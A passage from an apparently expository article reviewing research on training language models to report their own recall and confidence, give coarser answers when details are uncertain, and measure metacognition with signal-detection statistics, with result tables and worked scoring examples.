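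| Answerable | Yes | Wrong answer | −1.5 |
| Answerable | No | Anything | −1.0 |
| Not answerable | No | Valid explanation | +0.5 |
| Not answerable | No | Invalid explanation | −0.5 |
| Not answerable | Yes | Right answer | −0.5 |
| Not answerable | Yes | Wrong answer | −2.0 |

These values slightly favour answering. Suppose a question is answerable with probability *p*, and the model gets every answerable question right and every other question wrong. "Yes" then earns 4*p* − 2 on average, and "no" with a valid explanation earns 0.5 − 1.5*p*, so "yes" is better whenever *p* is above about 0.45. The reward also includes small bonuses for correct formatting and a deduction of 0.001 points per character of reasoning. Five hundred characters of reasoning therefore cancel the 0.5 points for a justified "no", which discourages the longer thinking that can help a model recall a fact.

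### Gains and losses from the three stages

The table gives the results on the test questions. A wrong "yes" means the model said it could answer a question that it got wrong, and a wrong "no" means it said it couldn't answer one that it got right.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Wrong "yes", share of wrong answers | Wrong "no", share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.122 |
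| After the facts | 0.679 | 0.603 | 0.601 | 0.283 |
| After the judgment | 0.699 | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.187 |
| After the whole response | 0.692 | 0.809 | 0.432 | 0.184 |

Training made the judgments better overall, but the model also judged "no" more often on questions it could answer correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong "yes" judgments fell from about 224 to 133, while wrong "no" judgments rose from about 82 to 127. If the model refused whenever it judged "no", users would miss about 45 more right answers than before training.

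EliCal, an existing adapter for expressing confidence, also reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, which had not been taught any new facts, but it lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 62.2%. Fu and colleagues' method reaches a similar AUROC after an update, whereas EliCal reached only 0.644 on the model updated by ordinary fine-tuning.

A simpler procedure may achieve similar results. In the preliminary experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B first on facts and then on yes-or-no judgments gave an AUROC of 0.824. The two results aren't directly comparable, because that experiment had a different baseline and the model still said "yes" for 57% of the questions it got wrong. But it is unclear how much the more elaborate training contributes.

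The evidence that judgments need continual retraining is stronger. Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts in turn. When a judgment adapter was trained after the first batch and then left unchanged, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 and its wrong "yes" rate rose from 46% to 75%. Adapters retrained after each batch kept an AUROC near 0.80, and their wrong "yes" rate ended at 20%.

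The method worked less well on another question set and on some other models. When the researchers repeated the full training on Natural Questions, AUROC rose only from 0.629 to 0.647. Two Llama 2 models learned the new answers but stayed at chance even after direct training on yes-or-no judgments. In a test on Qwen3 8B, the third stage pushed nearly all scores to 0 or 1, leaving almost no intermediate scores to report.

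Even after training on right and wrong answers, the model's judgment could be misled by incorrect information, as the human feeling of knowing can. When the researchers put related but incorrect sentences before a question, the average score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 while accuracy fell slightly. Among questions the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, scores were higher when it repeated the same wrong answer. Koriat found that wrong letters also strengthen people's feeling of knowing.

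### Scoring the answer and the report together

Fu and colleagues used the model's answers to label its judgments. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, instead had the model answer a trivia question in one conversation and reply "yes" or "no" in a separate one when asked whether it knows the answer. They gave the answer and the yes-or-no report a single score.

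| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, "yes" earns 2*p* on average and "no" always earns 1, so the model should say "yes" when *p* is above 0.5. If only accurate reports were rewarded, the model could score perfectly by answering every question wrongly and saying "no". Under this reward, that strategy earns 1 point per question, while a right answer with an accurate report earns 2. However, when the model says "no", it gains nothing from a right answer.

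To train with this score, Park and colleagues used an *evolution strategy*. They made many copies of the model, added small random changes to each copy's weights and scored every copy on both questions. They then moved the original weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly, and repeated the process. They chose this method because ordinary gradient-based training can't easily assign credit across two separate conversations. Fu and colleagues avoided that problem by marking the answers first.

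Park and colleagues measured the reports with a version of *d′*, the signal detection measure that separates ability from readiness to say "yes". It compares how often a model says "yes" on questions it gets right with how often it does so on questions it gets wrong. Simple agreement between reports and results can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's reports matched its results 91% of the time, but its *d′* was only 0.68. The agreement was high mostly because the model answered 93% of the questions correctly and said "yes" to 96% of them.

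Training on trivia raised *d′* in all five open models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their scores rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02, about level with GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). When Qwen2.5 3B reported knowing an answer, it was wrong 54% of the time before training and 30% afterwards. Its reports of not knowing hardly became more reliable, since it answered 33% of those questions correctly before training and 31% afterwards.

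The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Under the strictest measure, a question counted only if the answer's correctness, the yes-or-no report and the choice to answer or refuse all agreed. The share of questions that met this standard rose from 29% to 60% for Qwen2.5 3B.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the reports only reflected how familiar the questions were. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained it to report its recall on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, *d′* rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which suggests that the skill extends to recently learned facts.

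This control is weaker than it looks, because the model got about half the fictional questions right after learning half of them, and may have succeeded mainly on those it had seen. If so, it could judge well by recognizing questions from fine-tuning. Simple agreement between reports and results also fell, from 54% to 49%, so the model still set the threshold between "yes" and "no" poorly.

### Training a model to match its own consistency

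A model can also report its state of recall faithfully when what it recalls is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and colleagues, trains models to state a confidence that matches how consistently they answer, as Yona and colleagues recommend. By this standard, a model that always answers "isolationism" should say it is certain, even though the right answer is "unilateralism".

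The model writes a confidence after each sentence, and the researchers compare it with the agreement among sampled responses. Let *F* be the share of sentences for which the two are close enough. The model also has to predict *F*. The accuracy of this second judgment is

*Z* = 1 − (predicted *F* − actual *F*)².

For each question, reinforcement learning compares several responses and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The score combines faithfulness, correctness, agreement between confidence and truth, and formatting. Liu and colleagues change one part of this calculation. If a response is more faithful than average, they multiply its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*.

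Suppose a response has four sentences and three of them have faithful confidences, so *F* is 0.75. If this is 0.2 above average and the model predicted 0.75 exactly, *Z* is 1 and the advantage doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If the model had predicted 0.15, *Z* would be 0.64 and the advantage would be 0.328. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no adjustment, so a good prediction can't compensate for an unfaithful answer.

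They trained on 2,000 questions and tested on ten sets. The score for faithfulness runs from 0 to 1.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the model's predictions of its own faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The difference for Qwen was large mainly because standard reinforcement learning worked on the training task (0.75) but failed on most of the others, while the new method transferred much better. Part of the benefit may come from giving more weight to faithfulness, since the multiplier is above 1 for nearly every response it affects. This comparison alone can't separate that effect from the value of accurate predictions.

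More faithful reports are not necessarily more truthful. The squared gap between Llama's consistency and its accuracy was 0.26 after the new training, compared with 0.20 after standard reinforcement learning.

### Training also needs examples of ignorance

The choice of training questions can make even good labels useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports such a failure in a preregistered experiment. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most frequent answer followed by that confidence.

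The plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions for which the most frequent answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, the project should have stopped there.

Cacioli traced the failure to the filter, which had removed nearly all the questions with low-confidence labels. Most of the remaining labels were 95%, so the model could fit them by outputting 95% every time, which is close to what it already did. He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. In a control with shuffled labels, AUROC was 0.501, so the model trained on the unshuffled labels had learned more than a new format.

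Training on the larger set was not part of the original plan, and the result comes from one small model and a single training run, so it needs replication. Accuracy again fell below its level before training, to 49.7%. The false statements in the larger set can't fully explain this drop, because training on the filtered set lowered accuracy by nearly as much. A classifier reading the original model's middle layer had reached 0.837, so the trained reports still left out some of the available information.

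The model learned to use almost only two levels of confidence, stating 5% for 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% for 498. It was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second, so both numbers were too extreme. The labels had encouraged this, since on 85% of the training questions the model had got all ten of its answers right or all ten wrong. If a developer wants a model to report intermediate states, the training set has to contain enough of them.

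### An illustrative scale of recall states

These six training studies all taught a model to give a yes-or-no judgment, a refusal or a confidence level. None trained a scale that separates recognising an answer from only knowing the subject. The example below uses invented results to show how researchers could construct labels for such a scale. Four models answer the same question: which band made its debut at the Boardwalk in Manchester?

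The researchers first ask each model the question 20 times. If it never gives the right answer, they offer it a choice of four bands, in four different orders. They then ask 20 more times with the hint that the name begins with *O*, and 20 times without it. A model may fail all these tests whether or not it knows the Boardwalk club, so the researchers also ask several other questions about the club, such as what kind of place it was.

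| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in 20 attempts | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oasis chosen, out of 4 orders | – | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Right with the hint, out of 20 | – | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on the retry without it, out of 20 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other facts about the club | – | Some right | Some right | None right |
| Label | Recalled | Would recognise it | Familiar only | Unknown |

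Model A should answer "Oasis". Model B should answer that it can't name the band but would recognise the name. Model C should answer that it has heard of the club but doesn't know who first played there, and Model D should answer "I don't know".

The thresholds are partly a matter of choice. Xia and colleagues count a word as known if at least 6 of 20 samples are right, but a model trained to answer at that level could be wrong 70% of the time. For the label "recalled", requiring more than half, as Calderon and colleagues do, is safer. For "would recognise it", Xia and colleagues' rule of three correct choices out of four is reasonable, but a model that arbitrarily chose one option and kept to it however the options were ordered would pass a quarter of the time. Requiring the hint to work as well would remove many of those cases.

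Some results will fit none of the labels. A model may recall the answer in 4 of 20 attempts, or fail the recognition test and then produce the answer from its first letter. Forcing these cases into a category would teach the model to make false reports, while dropping them would leave it untrained on borderline cases. One solution is to train the model to give a probability for each label, with a penalty equal to the squared error summed over the four labels. If it gives 0.7 to "would recognise it", 0.2 to "familiar only" and 0.1 to "unknown", the penalty is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 when "would recognise it" is correct and 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34 when "unknown" is correct.

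The tests take a lot of compute. Each question the model fails takes at least 64 runs, so 5,000 such questions would take at least 320,000 runs, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should repeat the tests whenever the model learns new facts. Researchers would also need to hold the model's test answers fixed while training its reports. Otherwise the model could make its reports more accurate by failing every test and always saying "unknown".

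A model might not be able to learn to separate "would recognise it" from the two labels below it. Training can only teach a model to report a difference that its activations reflect in some way. The signals Xia and colleagues computed barely separated the words a model would recognise from those it wouldn't. Their models had not been trained to make such reports, but several of the signals did not depend on what the models said.

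Xia and colleagues' data would also recreate the problem that made Cacioli's first attempt fail. Qwen2.5 72B recognised 253 of the English words it had failed to name, and clearly failed to recognise only 18. A model could therefore be right on about 93% of these words by always saying "I would recognise it". Xia and colleagues tried to find more unrecognised words by choosing rarer ones, but this failed because the wrong options became easier to eliminate. They conclude that the test needs harder wrong options, which would make "I would recognise it" a stronger claim and a less common label.

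## Giving a coarser answer when the details are missing

A model that recalls only part of a birthday can *hedge* a precise claim ("It's probably 14 October") or make a *coarser* one ("It's sometime in autumn"). Hedging warns the user but leaves the date just as likely to be wrong. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that a hedge on a full date also doesn't show whether the day, month or year is in doubt. A coarser claim omits the doubtful part, and what remains may well be true.

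Training a model to state its confidence teaches it to hedge. To give a good coarser answer, the model also has to find the level of detail its information supports.

### How people choose a level of detail

People sometimes prefer a narrow estimate that is wrong to a wide one that is right. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates by preference. In one case, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300. The researchers told them that the true number was 159, and 90% still preferred 140–150.

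Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between informativeness, which falls as the range widens, and accuracy, which they measure as the error divided by the width of the range. The midpoint of 140–150 is off by 14, or 1.4 times the width. The midpoint of 50–300 is off by 16, or 0.06 times the width, but that range is 25 times as wide and gives very little information.

People who give estimates make a similar trade-off. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 44 students answered 42 questions as if a friend had asked them in conversation. For each question, they marked an interval on one of several scales, with units such as centuries, decades or single years. Their intervals contained the truth 55% of the time. Apart from the top scale, which covered every possible answer, this share was broadly similar for coarse and fine scales, so the students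 evidently gave wider answers when they knew less. But when Yaniv and Foster asked another group for intervals that were 95% certain to contain the truth, only 43% of the intervals did. A person's range indicates roughly how large the error might be, but it doesn't guarantee that the truth lies inside it.

In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) examined how people choose between a precise answer and a coarser one. Forty students answered 40 questions twice, once with a narrow interval and once with a wide one. For example, they gave a 3-year interval and a 10-year interval for when Boris Becker last won the Wimbledon final. The students then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give.

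| Answer the student chose to give | Share of questions | Narrow answer right | Wide answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 41% | 50% | 88% |
| Wide | 59% | 21% | 67% |

The students tended to choose the wide answer when the narrow one was likely to be wrong. The answers they chose were right 59% of the time, compared with 32% for all the narrow answers and 75% for all the wide ones.

In a second experiment, 32 students also estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their confidence in the narrow answer alone predicted 81% of their choices, compared with 70% for always predicting "wide". They seem to have given the narrow answer when they felt sure enough of it and the wide one otherwise. They also underestimated how much safer wide answers are. At the same stated confidence, wide answers were right about 26 percentage points more often than narrow ones.

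In a third experiment, students lost one shekel for a wrong answer and earned one for a right wide answer. A right narrow answer earned two shekels for half of the questions and five for the rest. If the narrow answer has probability *p* of being right and the wide one *q*, the expected earnings at the lower rate are 3*p* − 1 and 2*q* − 1, so the narrow answer pays better when *p* is more than two-thirds of *q*. At the higher rate, *p* only has to be more than one-third of *q*. Students chose the wide answer for 76% of the questions. On those questions, the wide answer was right 57% of the time and the narrow answer was right 17% of the time. This makes *p*/*q* about 0.30, so on average the wide answer was the better choice at either rate.

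Coarser answers can also hide forgetting. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a study in which people recalled a filmed robbery soon after seeing it or 40 days later. About 90% of their statements were correct both times, but the later ones were less detailed.

This strategy fails when people know very little, because any answer they are sure of is then too vague to be worth giving. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified. People therefore bluff too, especially when they can't answer "don't know" instead.

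### Scoring answers at several levels

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. When they asked ChatGPT for the birthday of a man named Mark Bils, its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. A standard benchmark would mark each answer as an error and give no credit for the correct year.

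The researchers built a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For example, if the question is where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England are all correct. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. A separate informativeness score is 1 for a match at the most detailed level and falls by a constant factor with each coarser level.

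They also proposed *decoding with response aggregation*, which produces coarser answers without training. The model answers the same question several times, and a language model then merges the answers into the most specific statement consistent with all of them. The three birthdays become "1958". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, the result is "I don't know".

The medium-sized version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, got 50% of questions wrong when answering normally. Both merging and an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced this to 35–37%. But the model refused about 20% of questions when given the instruction, while with merging it refused only 7% and gave correct but coarser answers to 20%.

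Merging also changed the results for obscure subjects. Accuracy fell steeply as subjects became less popular when only the most detailed answer counted, but it no longer fell when a correct answer at any level of detail counted. Yona and colleagues infer that models know rare subjects in less detail rather than not at all. They acknowledge that some of this apparent knowledge may be guessing. A model that knows nothing about a person with a Russian-sounding name can guess that the person was born in Russia, and would often be right. An answer can also be true but empty, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. When the researchers checked a sample of questions by hand, about 6% had an accepted answer that anyone could give without knowing who or what the question was about.

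### Training a model to choose the level

Merging requires several answers to every question. Ellinger and Groh, at the Technical University of Munich, instead trained models to give an answer at the right level on the first try. Their main training data concern the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people. They made the training examples separately for each model, as follows:

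1. The model answers each question 20 times.
2. Software finds the most detailed value that at least 16 of the 20 answers support. If the answers give different days and months but all fall in 1879, that value is 1879.
3. The researchers rewrite the model's own answers so that they state only this value.
4. If at least 16 answers are usable but no value has the support of 16, the training answer is "I don't know".

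This procedure is meant to teach the model to state only what it already says consistently. It never checks whether the shared value is true.

Answers such as founders and manufacturers have no fixed hierarchy like day, month and year, so the researchers used a recognition test for them. They took questions on six relations from Yona and colleagues' set, including who founded something and where someone studied. The accepted answers to one question about a person's education are "Rhodes University", "Makhanda, South Africa" and "South Africa". The researchers compared each correct answer with 20 wrong answers of the same kind and level. The model passed a level if it gave the correct answer a higher average token probability than all 20 wrong ones, under three wordings of the question. The training answer came from the most detailed level the model passed without failing a coarser one.

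This is a stricter test than choosing among four options, but it supplied only 69 to 85 examples per model, about three-quarters of them at the coarsest level, compared with more than 3,000 from repeated answers. Its examples also taught the model to *produce* an answer that it may only have been able to recognise, when "I would recognise the name" would have been a more literal report of its state.

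### What a correct year is worth

To compare answers at different levels, Ellinger and Groh measure how far each one narrows the possibilities. For dates, they start from a range of 1,000 years. The value of a correct answer is

log(1,000 / years remaining) / log(1,000 / length of one day in years).

A correct year narrows 1,000 possible years to one, so it is worth log 1,000 / log 365,000, or about 0.54. A correct day is worth 1. A wrong answer loses 1 point at any level of detail, and a refusal scores 0. If an answer worth *G* has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *pG* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/(1 + *G*).

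| Level of the answer | Value if right | Confidence needed to beat a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Day | 1 | 50% |

The coarser the answer, the surer the model has to be, because it risks the same penalty for a smaller gain.

Suppose a model is certain of the year and its best guess at the day has probability *p* of being right. Giving the year earns 0.54. Giving the day earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is higher only when *p* is above about 0.77. If the model is not certain of the year, the day has to be at least 0.77 times as probable as the year to be worth giving. For example, a model that is 90% sure of the year should name the day only if it is more than 69% sure of the day. The same kind of ratio determined the choice between narrow and wide answers in the experiment with shekels.

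The same method can score the autumn birthday, with 365 days as the starting range. Autumn narrows the range to 91 days, so a correct "sometime in autumn" scores log(365/91) / log 365, or 0.24. If that answer has a 0.9 probability of being correct, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1, or about 0.11. The full date, with a 0.01 probability of being correct, has an expected score of −0.98. This rule makes the partial answer the best choice by a small margin, unlike the benchmarks that give partial answers no credit.

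These values depend on assumptions. The starting range of 1,000 years is arbitrary, and someone planning a birthday party doesn't need the year. The penalty is also the same whether an answer is wrong by a day or a century.

### Results for four models

Ellinger and Groh tested the trained models on people who were not in the training data. The table gives the results for dates, where accuracy counts any correct answer, however coarse. The last column shows a simple alternative, in which the researchers removed any detail finer than a fixed level from the original model's answers. They chose the level that worked best on the test questions, which favours this alternative.

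| Model | Accuracy before and after training | Score before and after training | Score with the best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% → 56% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% → 70% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 0.30 |

Cutting Ministral's answers to the year, with no training, raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, so more than half of its wrong dates had the correct year but a wrong day or month. The trained model was right slightly less often than the year-only answers but scored twice as high, because it still gave the full date where its answers had been consistent.

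For LFM, the smallest model, training did no better on dates than reducing every answer to the century. Qwen did better with training than with this fixed level, but the difference could be due to chance. For Gemma, the fixed level was clearly better than training.

The results for places were mixed, and the scores depended heavily on the penalty for errors. Ministral's accuracy fell from 44% to 32%, but its score rose from −0.12 to 0.05. Judging from its scores with and without the penalty, errors fell from 56% of questions to 6%, while about 62% ended without an answer. Most of the improvement came from refusing rather than giving coarser answers. Merging 20 samples gave Ministral a higher score on places (0.17) but a much lower one on dates (−0.33).

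The researchers then asked about relations that were not in the training data: owners, spouses, record labels and authors. Accuracy rose for all four models, including from 20% to 53% for Qwen. In one successful case, LFM had attributed Voltaire's poem the *Henriade* to Jean Racine, but after training it replied that a French author wrote it.

Training also raised Gemma's accuracy, from 25% to 36%, but its wrong answers rose from 24% to 61% as its refusals fell from about half of these questions to 3%. Ellinger and Groh compared the two versions' answers to each question, ranking a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above an error. The original Gemma won 1,103 of these comparisons, and in 916 of those the trained model had replaced a refusal with a wrong answer.

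The training data probably contributed to this. Gemma can recall a lot about prominent people, so only 105 of its 4,414 training examples taught it to say "I don't know", compared with 748 of 3,491 for LFM. A model can stop refusing if it rarely sees a refusal in training, much as Cacioli's model learned nothing about low confidence from examples that were nearly all labelled 95%. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring only 16 of 20 answers to agree also made Gemma more likely to answer, but they did not train with other thresholds to test this.

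On three sets of new questions, all four models were more likely to give a coarser answer when the original model had given its own answer a low token probability, so they did not become equally vague on every question. The strength of this relation varied greatly. By one measure, the odds of a coarser answer were 11 times as high at low confidence for Qwen on one set, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on another.

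### Editing long texts claim by claim

A biography contains dozens of claims, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others in the same sentence. Refusing to write it would waste the reliable claims. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose *selective abstraction*, which adjusts each claim separately:

1. The model writes the text and splits it into short claims, each with one piece of information.
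2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of increasingly general versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and rates those too.
4. Software keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies.
5. The model combines the remaining claims into a new text.

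The model rates its confidence in the claims after writing them, when stated confidence tends to be more informative. These ratings worked better here than confidence based on token probabilities.

Goren and colleagues measure information much as Ellinger and Groh do, but by counting the people or things that fit a claim. The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 (1 − log 20,313 / log 12,352,844), and "born in England" scores 0.28. This method works for any claim whose matches someone can count.

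They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other topics. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, their method reduced the share of unsupported claims by a relative 21% for biographies and 13% for the other topics, averaged over different amounts of retained information. Compared with letting the model rewrite each uncertain claim in one step, the reductions were 7% for biographies and 8% for the other topics. People and language models generally preferred the edited texts to the originals.

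Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers marked errors. Their fact-checking program counts a claim as unsupported if it finds no evidence on Wikipedia, and evidence for a general claim is easier to find. A true but obscure detail could therefore count as an error until the model replaces it with something vaguer.

### Empty answers and consistent mistakes

In one example from Goren and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor. In the original, 70% of the claims had no support. With a threshold of 75, that share fell to 38%, and the text kept 68% of its information. With a threshold of 98, it fell to 17%, but the text kept only 18% of its information and said that Cukor "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

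Ellinger and Groh tested for this problem by comparing their models' answers with fixed replies that are true of any subject, such as "was written by an author". On the new relations, only 32–34% of each trained model's answers were both correct and more informative than the fixed reply. For Qwen, another 19% were correct but no more informative, and these made up over a third of its 53% accuracy. Even so, training increased the number of correct answers that were more informative than the fixed reply for all four models.

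A false answer that a model repeats consistently is harder to catch. Gemma gave the chemist Harold Urey's date of birth as 29 January 1898, but he was born on 29 April 1893. All 20 of its sampled answers agreed on 1898, so the trained model gave that year. All 20 answers about Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, gave his place of death as Nairobi, although he died in Mombasa. Selective abstraction has the same weakness, because it doesn't change claims in which the model has high confidence. With a threshold of 75, it correctly shortened Cukor's date of birth to the 1890s in his biography, but it left his date of death as 11 August 1993, which is ten years too late.

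For Urey, the coarser answer may even be worse than the original, because a reader who sees the model leave out the day and month could reasonably assume that it has checked the year. Removing details that vary from one answer to the next doesn't help when the model repeats the same error in every answer.

### Partial knowledge that fits no level

All these methods replace a specific answer with a broader category, but people with partial knowledge often narrow an answer to a few candidates instead. In a blog post, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author give the example of predicting who will win the Republican nomination. "Trump" is more informative than "Trump or DeSantis", but less likely to be right.

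Suppose a model gives 14 March 1879 in 10 of 20 answers and 2 May 1905 in the other 10. The two dates share no year, decade or century, so Ellinger and Groh's procedure would train the model to say "I don't know". But if one of the dates is right, the model has narrowed 1,000 years to two days. Their formula would give that a score of log(365,000/2) / log 365,000, or 0.95, compared with 0.54 for a correct year. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that "either A or B" answers can be useful, but their scoring software can't evaluate them, and it gives any answer it can't interpret −1, the same as an error.

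Fixed levels also cause problems at their boundaries. A model whose answers are split between 1899 and 1901 could truthfully say "around 1900", but no single decade or century contains both years. The students in Goldsmith and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because they could place an interval of a given width anywhere.

Other fragments, such as the first letter or number of syllables that people report in a tip-of-the-tongue state, don't fit on the ladder. Goren and colleagues' measure could in principle give them a value, since someone could count how many names begin with *S*. But they instruct the model to use only broader terms, so it would replace an uncertain name with "a novelist" and omit the letter.

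## Testing whether a partial report is true and useful

When asked which band made its debut at the Boardwalk in Manchester, a trained model might reply, "It's familiar, but I can't retrieve it." If it gave a less specific answer instead, such as "a British rock band," a grader could check that against the correct answer, Oasis. The reply about familiarity describes the model rather than the band, so checking it requires evidence beyond the answer key.

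### Prediction, cause and experience

The reply could mean any of three things.

As a *prediction*, the report means that the model would probably pick Oasis from a list, or produce the name after a hint or more thinking. Researchers can check this with recognition and hint tests like those of Xia and colleagues, or by letting the model think for longer. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the report reflects what the model recalled about Oasis. A model that calls everything about British music "familiar" would also predict well if it usually recognises British bands.

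Read as a claim about *cause*, a partial report means that the model replied this way because of its own state of recall, such as a link between the club and the band that is too weak to produce the name. Passing a recognition test doesn't show this. Researchers have to change that state while keeping the question fixed and see whether the reply changes, or show that the reply contains information about the model that an outside observer lacks. Kumaran and colleagues used the first method to study confidence in complete answers, and changed a model's confidence rating by swapping its activations.

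If a partial report is read as a claim about *experience*, it means that the model feels something like what a person feels when a name won't come. None of these tests can establish that. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn against equating accurate self-monitoring with awareness even in people. Someone who vividly hallucinates an object will be confident and wrong, so their self-monitoring will look poor even though they are having an experience. Patients with blindsight can respond to things they report not seeing, and some have hunches that predict when their responses are right.

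Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, points out that language models' training text includes a great deal of human writing about inner life, so they can produce convincing introspection from memory. Developers can at least choose words that don't imply a feeling. For example, a model could say "I can't name the band, but I would probably recognise it", a prediction that developers can test by offering a list of options, instead of "it's on the tip of my tongue", which suggests an experience that nobody can check.

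### Separating self-monitoring from ability and response style

To test the prediction, researchers need a score for how well a model's reports match its results, but many such scores also change for other reasons. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) names three variables that should not affect a measure of self-monitoring: skill at the task, a preference for one response, and a general tendency to report high or low confidence.

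The table shows results for four invented models. Each model is given proposed answers, all of them names and half of them correct. It accepts or rejects each name, then reports whether it is sure of that decision. Model A accepts 84% of the correct names and 16% of the incorrect ones, which gives a *d′* of 2. B and D have the same *d′*. C accepts 69% of the correct names and 31% of the incorrect ones, for a *d′* of 1.

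| Model | Right decisions | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong | Gamma | AUROC | meta-*d′* | meta-*d′*/*d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 59% | 14% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 84% | 19% | 1% | 0.93 | 0.59 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 69% | 45% | 22% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 84% | 45% | 22% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.5 |

Models A and B have the same evidence about their own errors, but B says "sure" only when that evidence is very strong. B therefore says "not sure" for both decisions in most pairs, which makes them ties. Gamma ignores ties, and in the few remaining pairs the right decision nearly always has the higher confidence, so gamma rises to 0.93. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it falls towards 0.5. Both scores change because B is more cautious about saying "sure", even though it monitors itself as well as A does.

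Psychologists such as Fleming (2017, *HMeta-d*) call the AUROC used here *type-2* AUROC because it concerns judgments about one's own decisions and not about the world. It depends here on how readily a model says "sure" because the models report only two levels of confidence. In principle, a finer scale would remove this dependence.

It still depends on skill, as *The future of metacognition research* (2024) stresses. A model that is better at telling correct names from incorrect ones also has better evidence about its own decisions, so D should monitor itself better than C. Yet the two have the same gamma and AUROC.

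*Meta-d′* shows D's shortfall. It is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence reports as informative as the model's. An ideal observer uses all the evidence behind a decision when reporting confidence. D has a *meta-d′* of 1 but a *d′* of 2. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, a ratio Fleming and Lau call *metacognitive efficiency*, so D's confidence report leaves out half of the evidence available for the decision.

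The method assumes that the task has two alternatives and that the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread, so it suits a recognition test better than an open question, which has no obvious *d′*. The ratio also becomes unstable when *d′* is small. We can't tell from a low ratio alone whether the evidence became noisier on its way to the report or the threshold for "sure" kept shifting.

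Fleming and Lau also advise against a simpler score that applies the ordinary *d′* formula to the two "sure" columns. It gives about 1.3 for A and 1.5 for B, so caution raises the score. Park and colleagues' measure has this form, so small differences between their models could reflect response style. Their gains from training were probably too large for response style alone to explain.

### Baselines from the question and from other models

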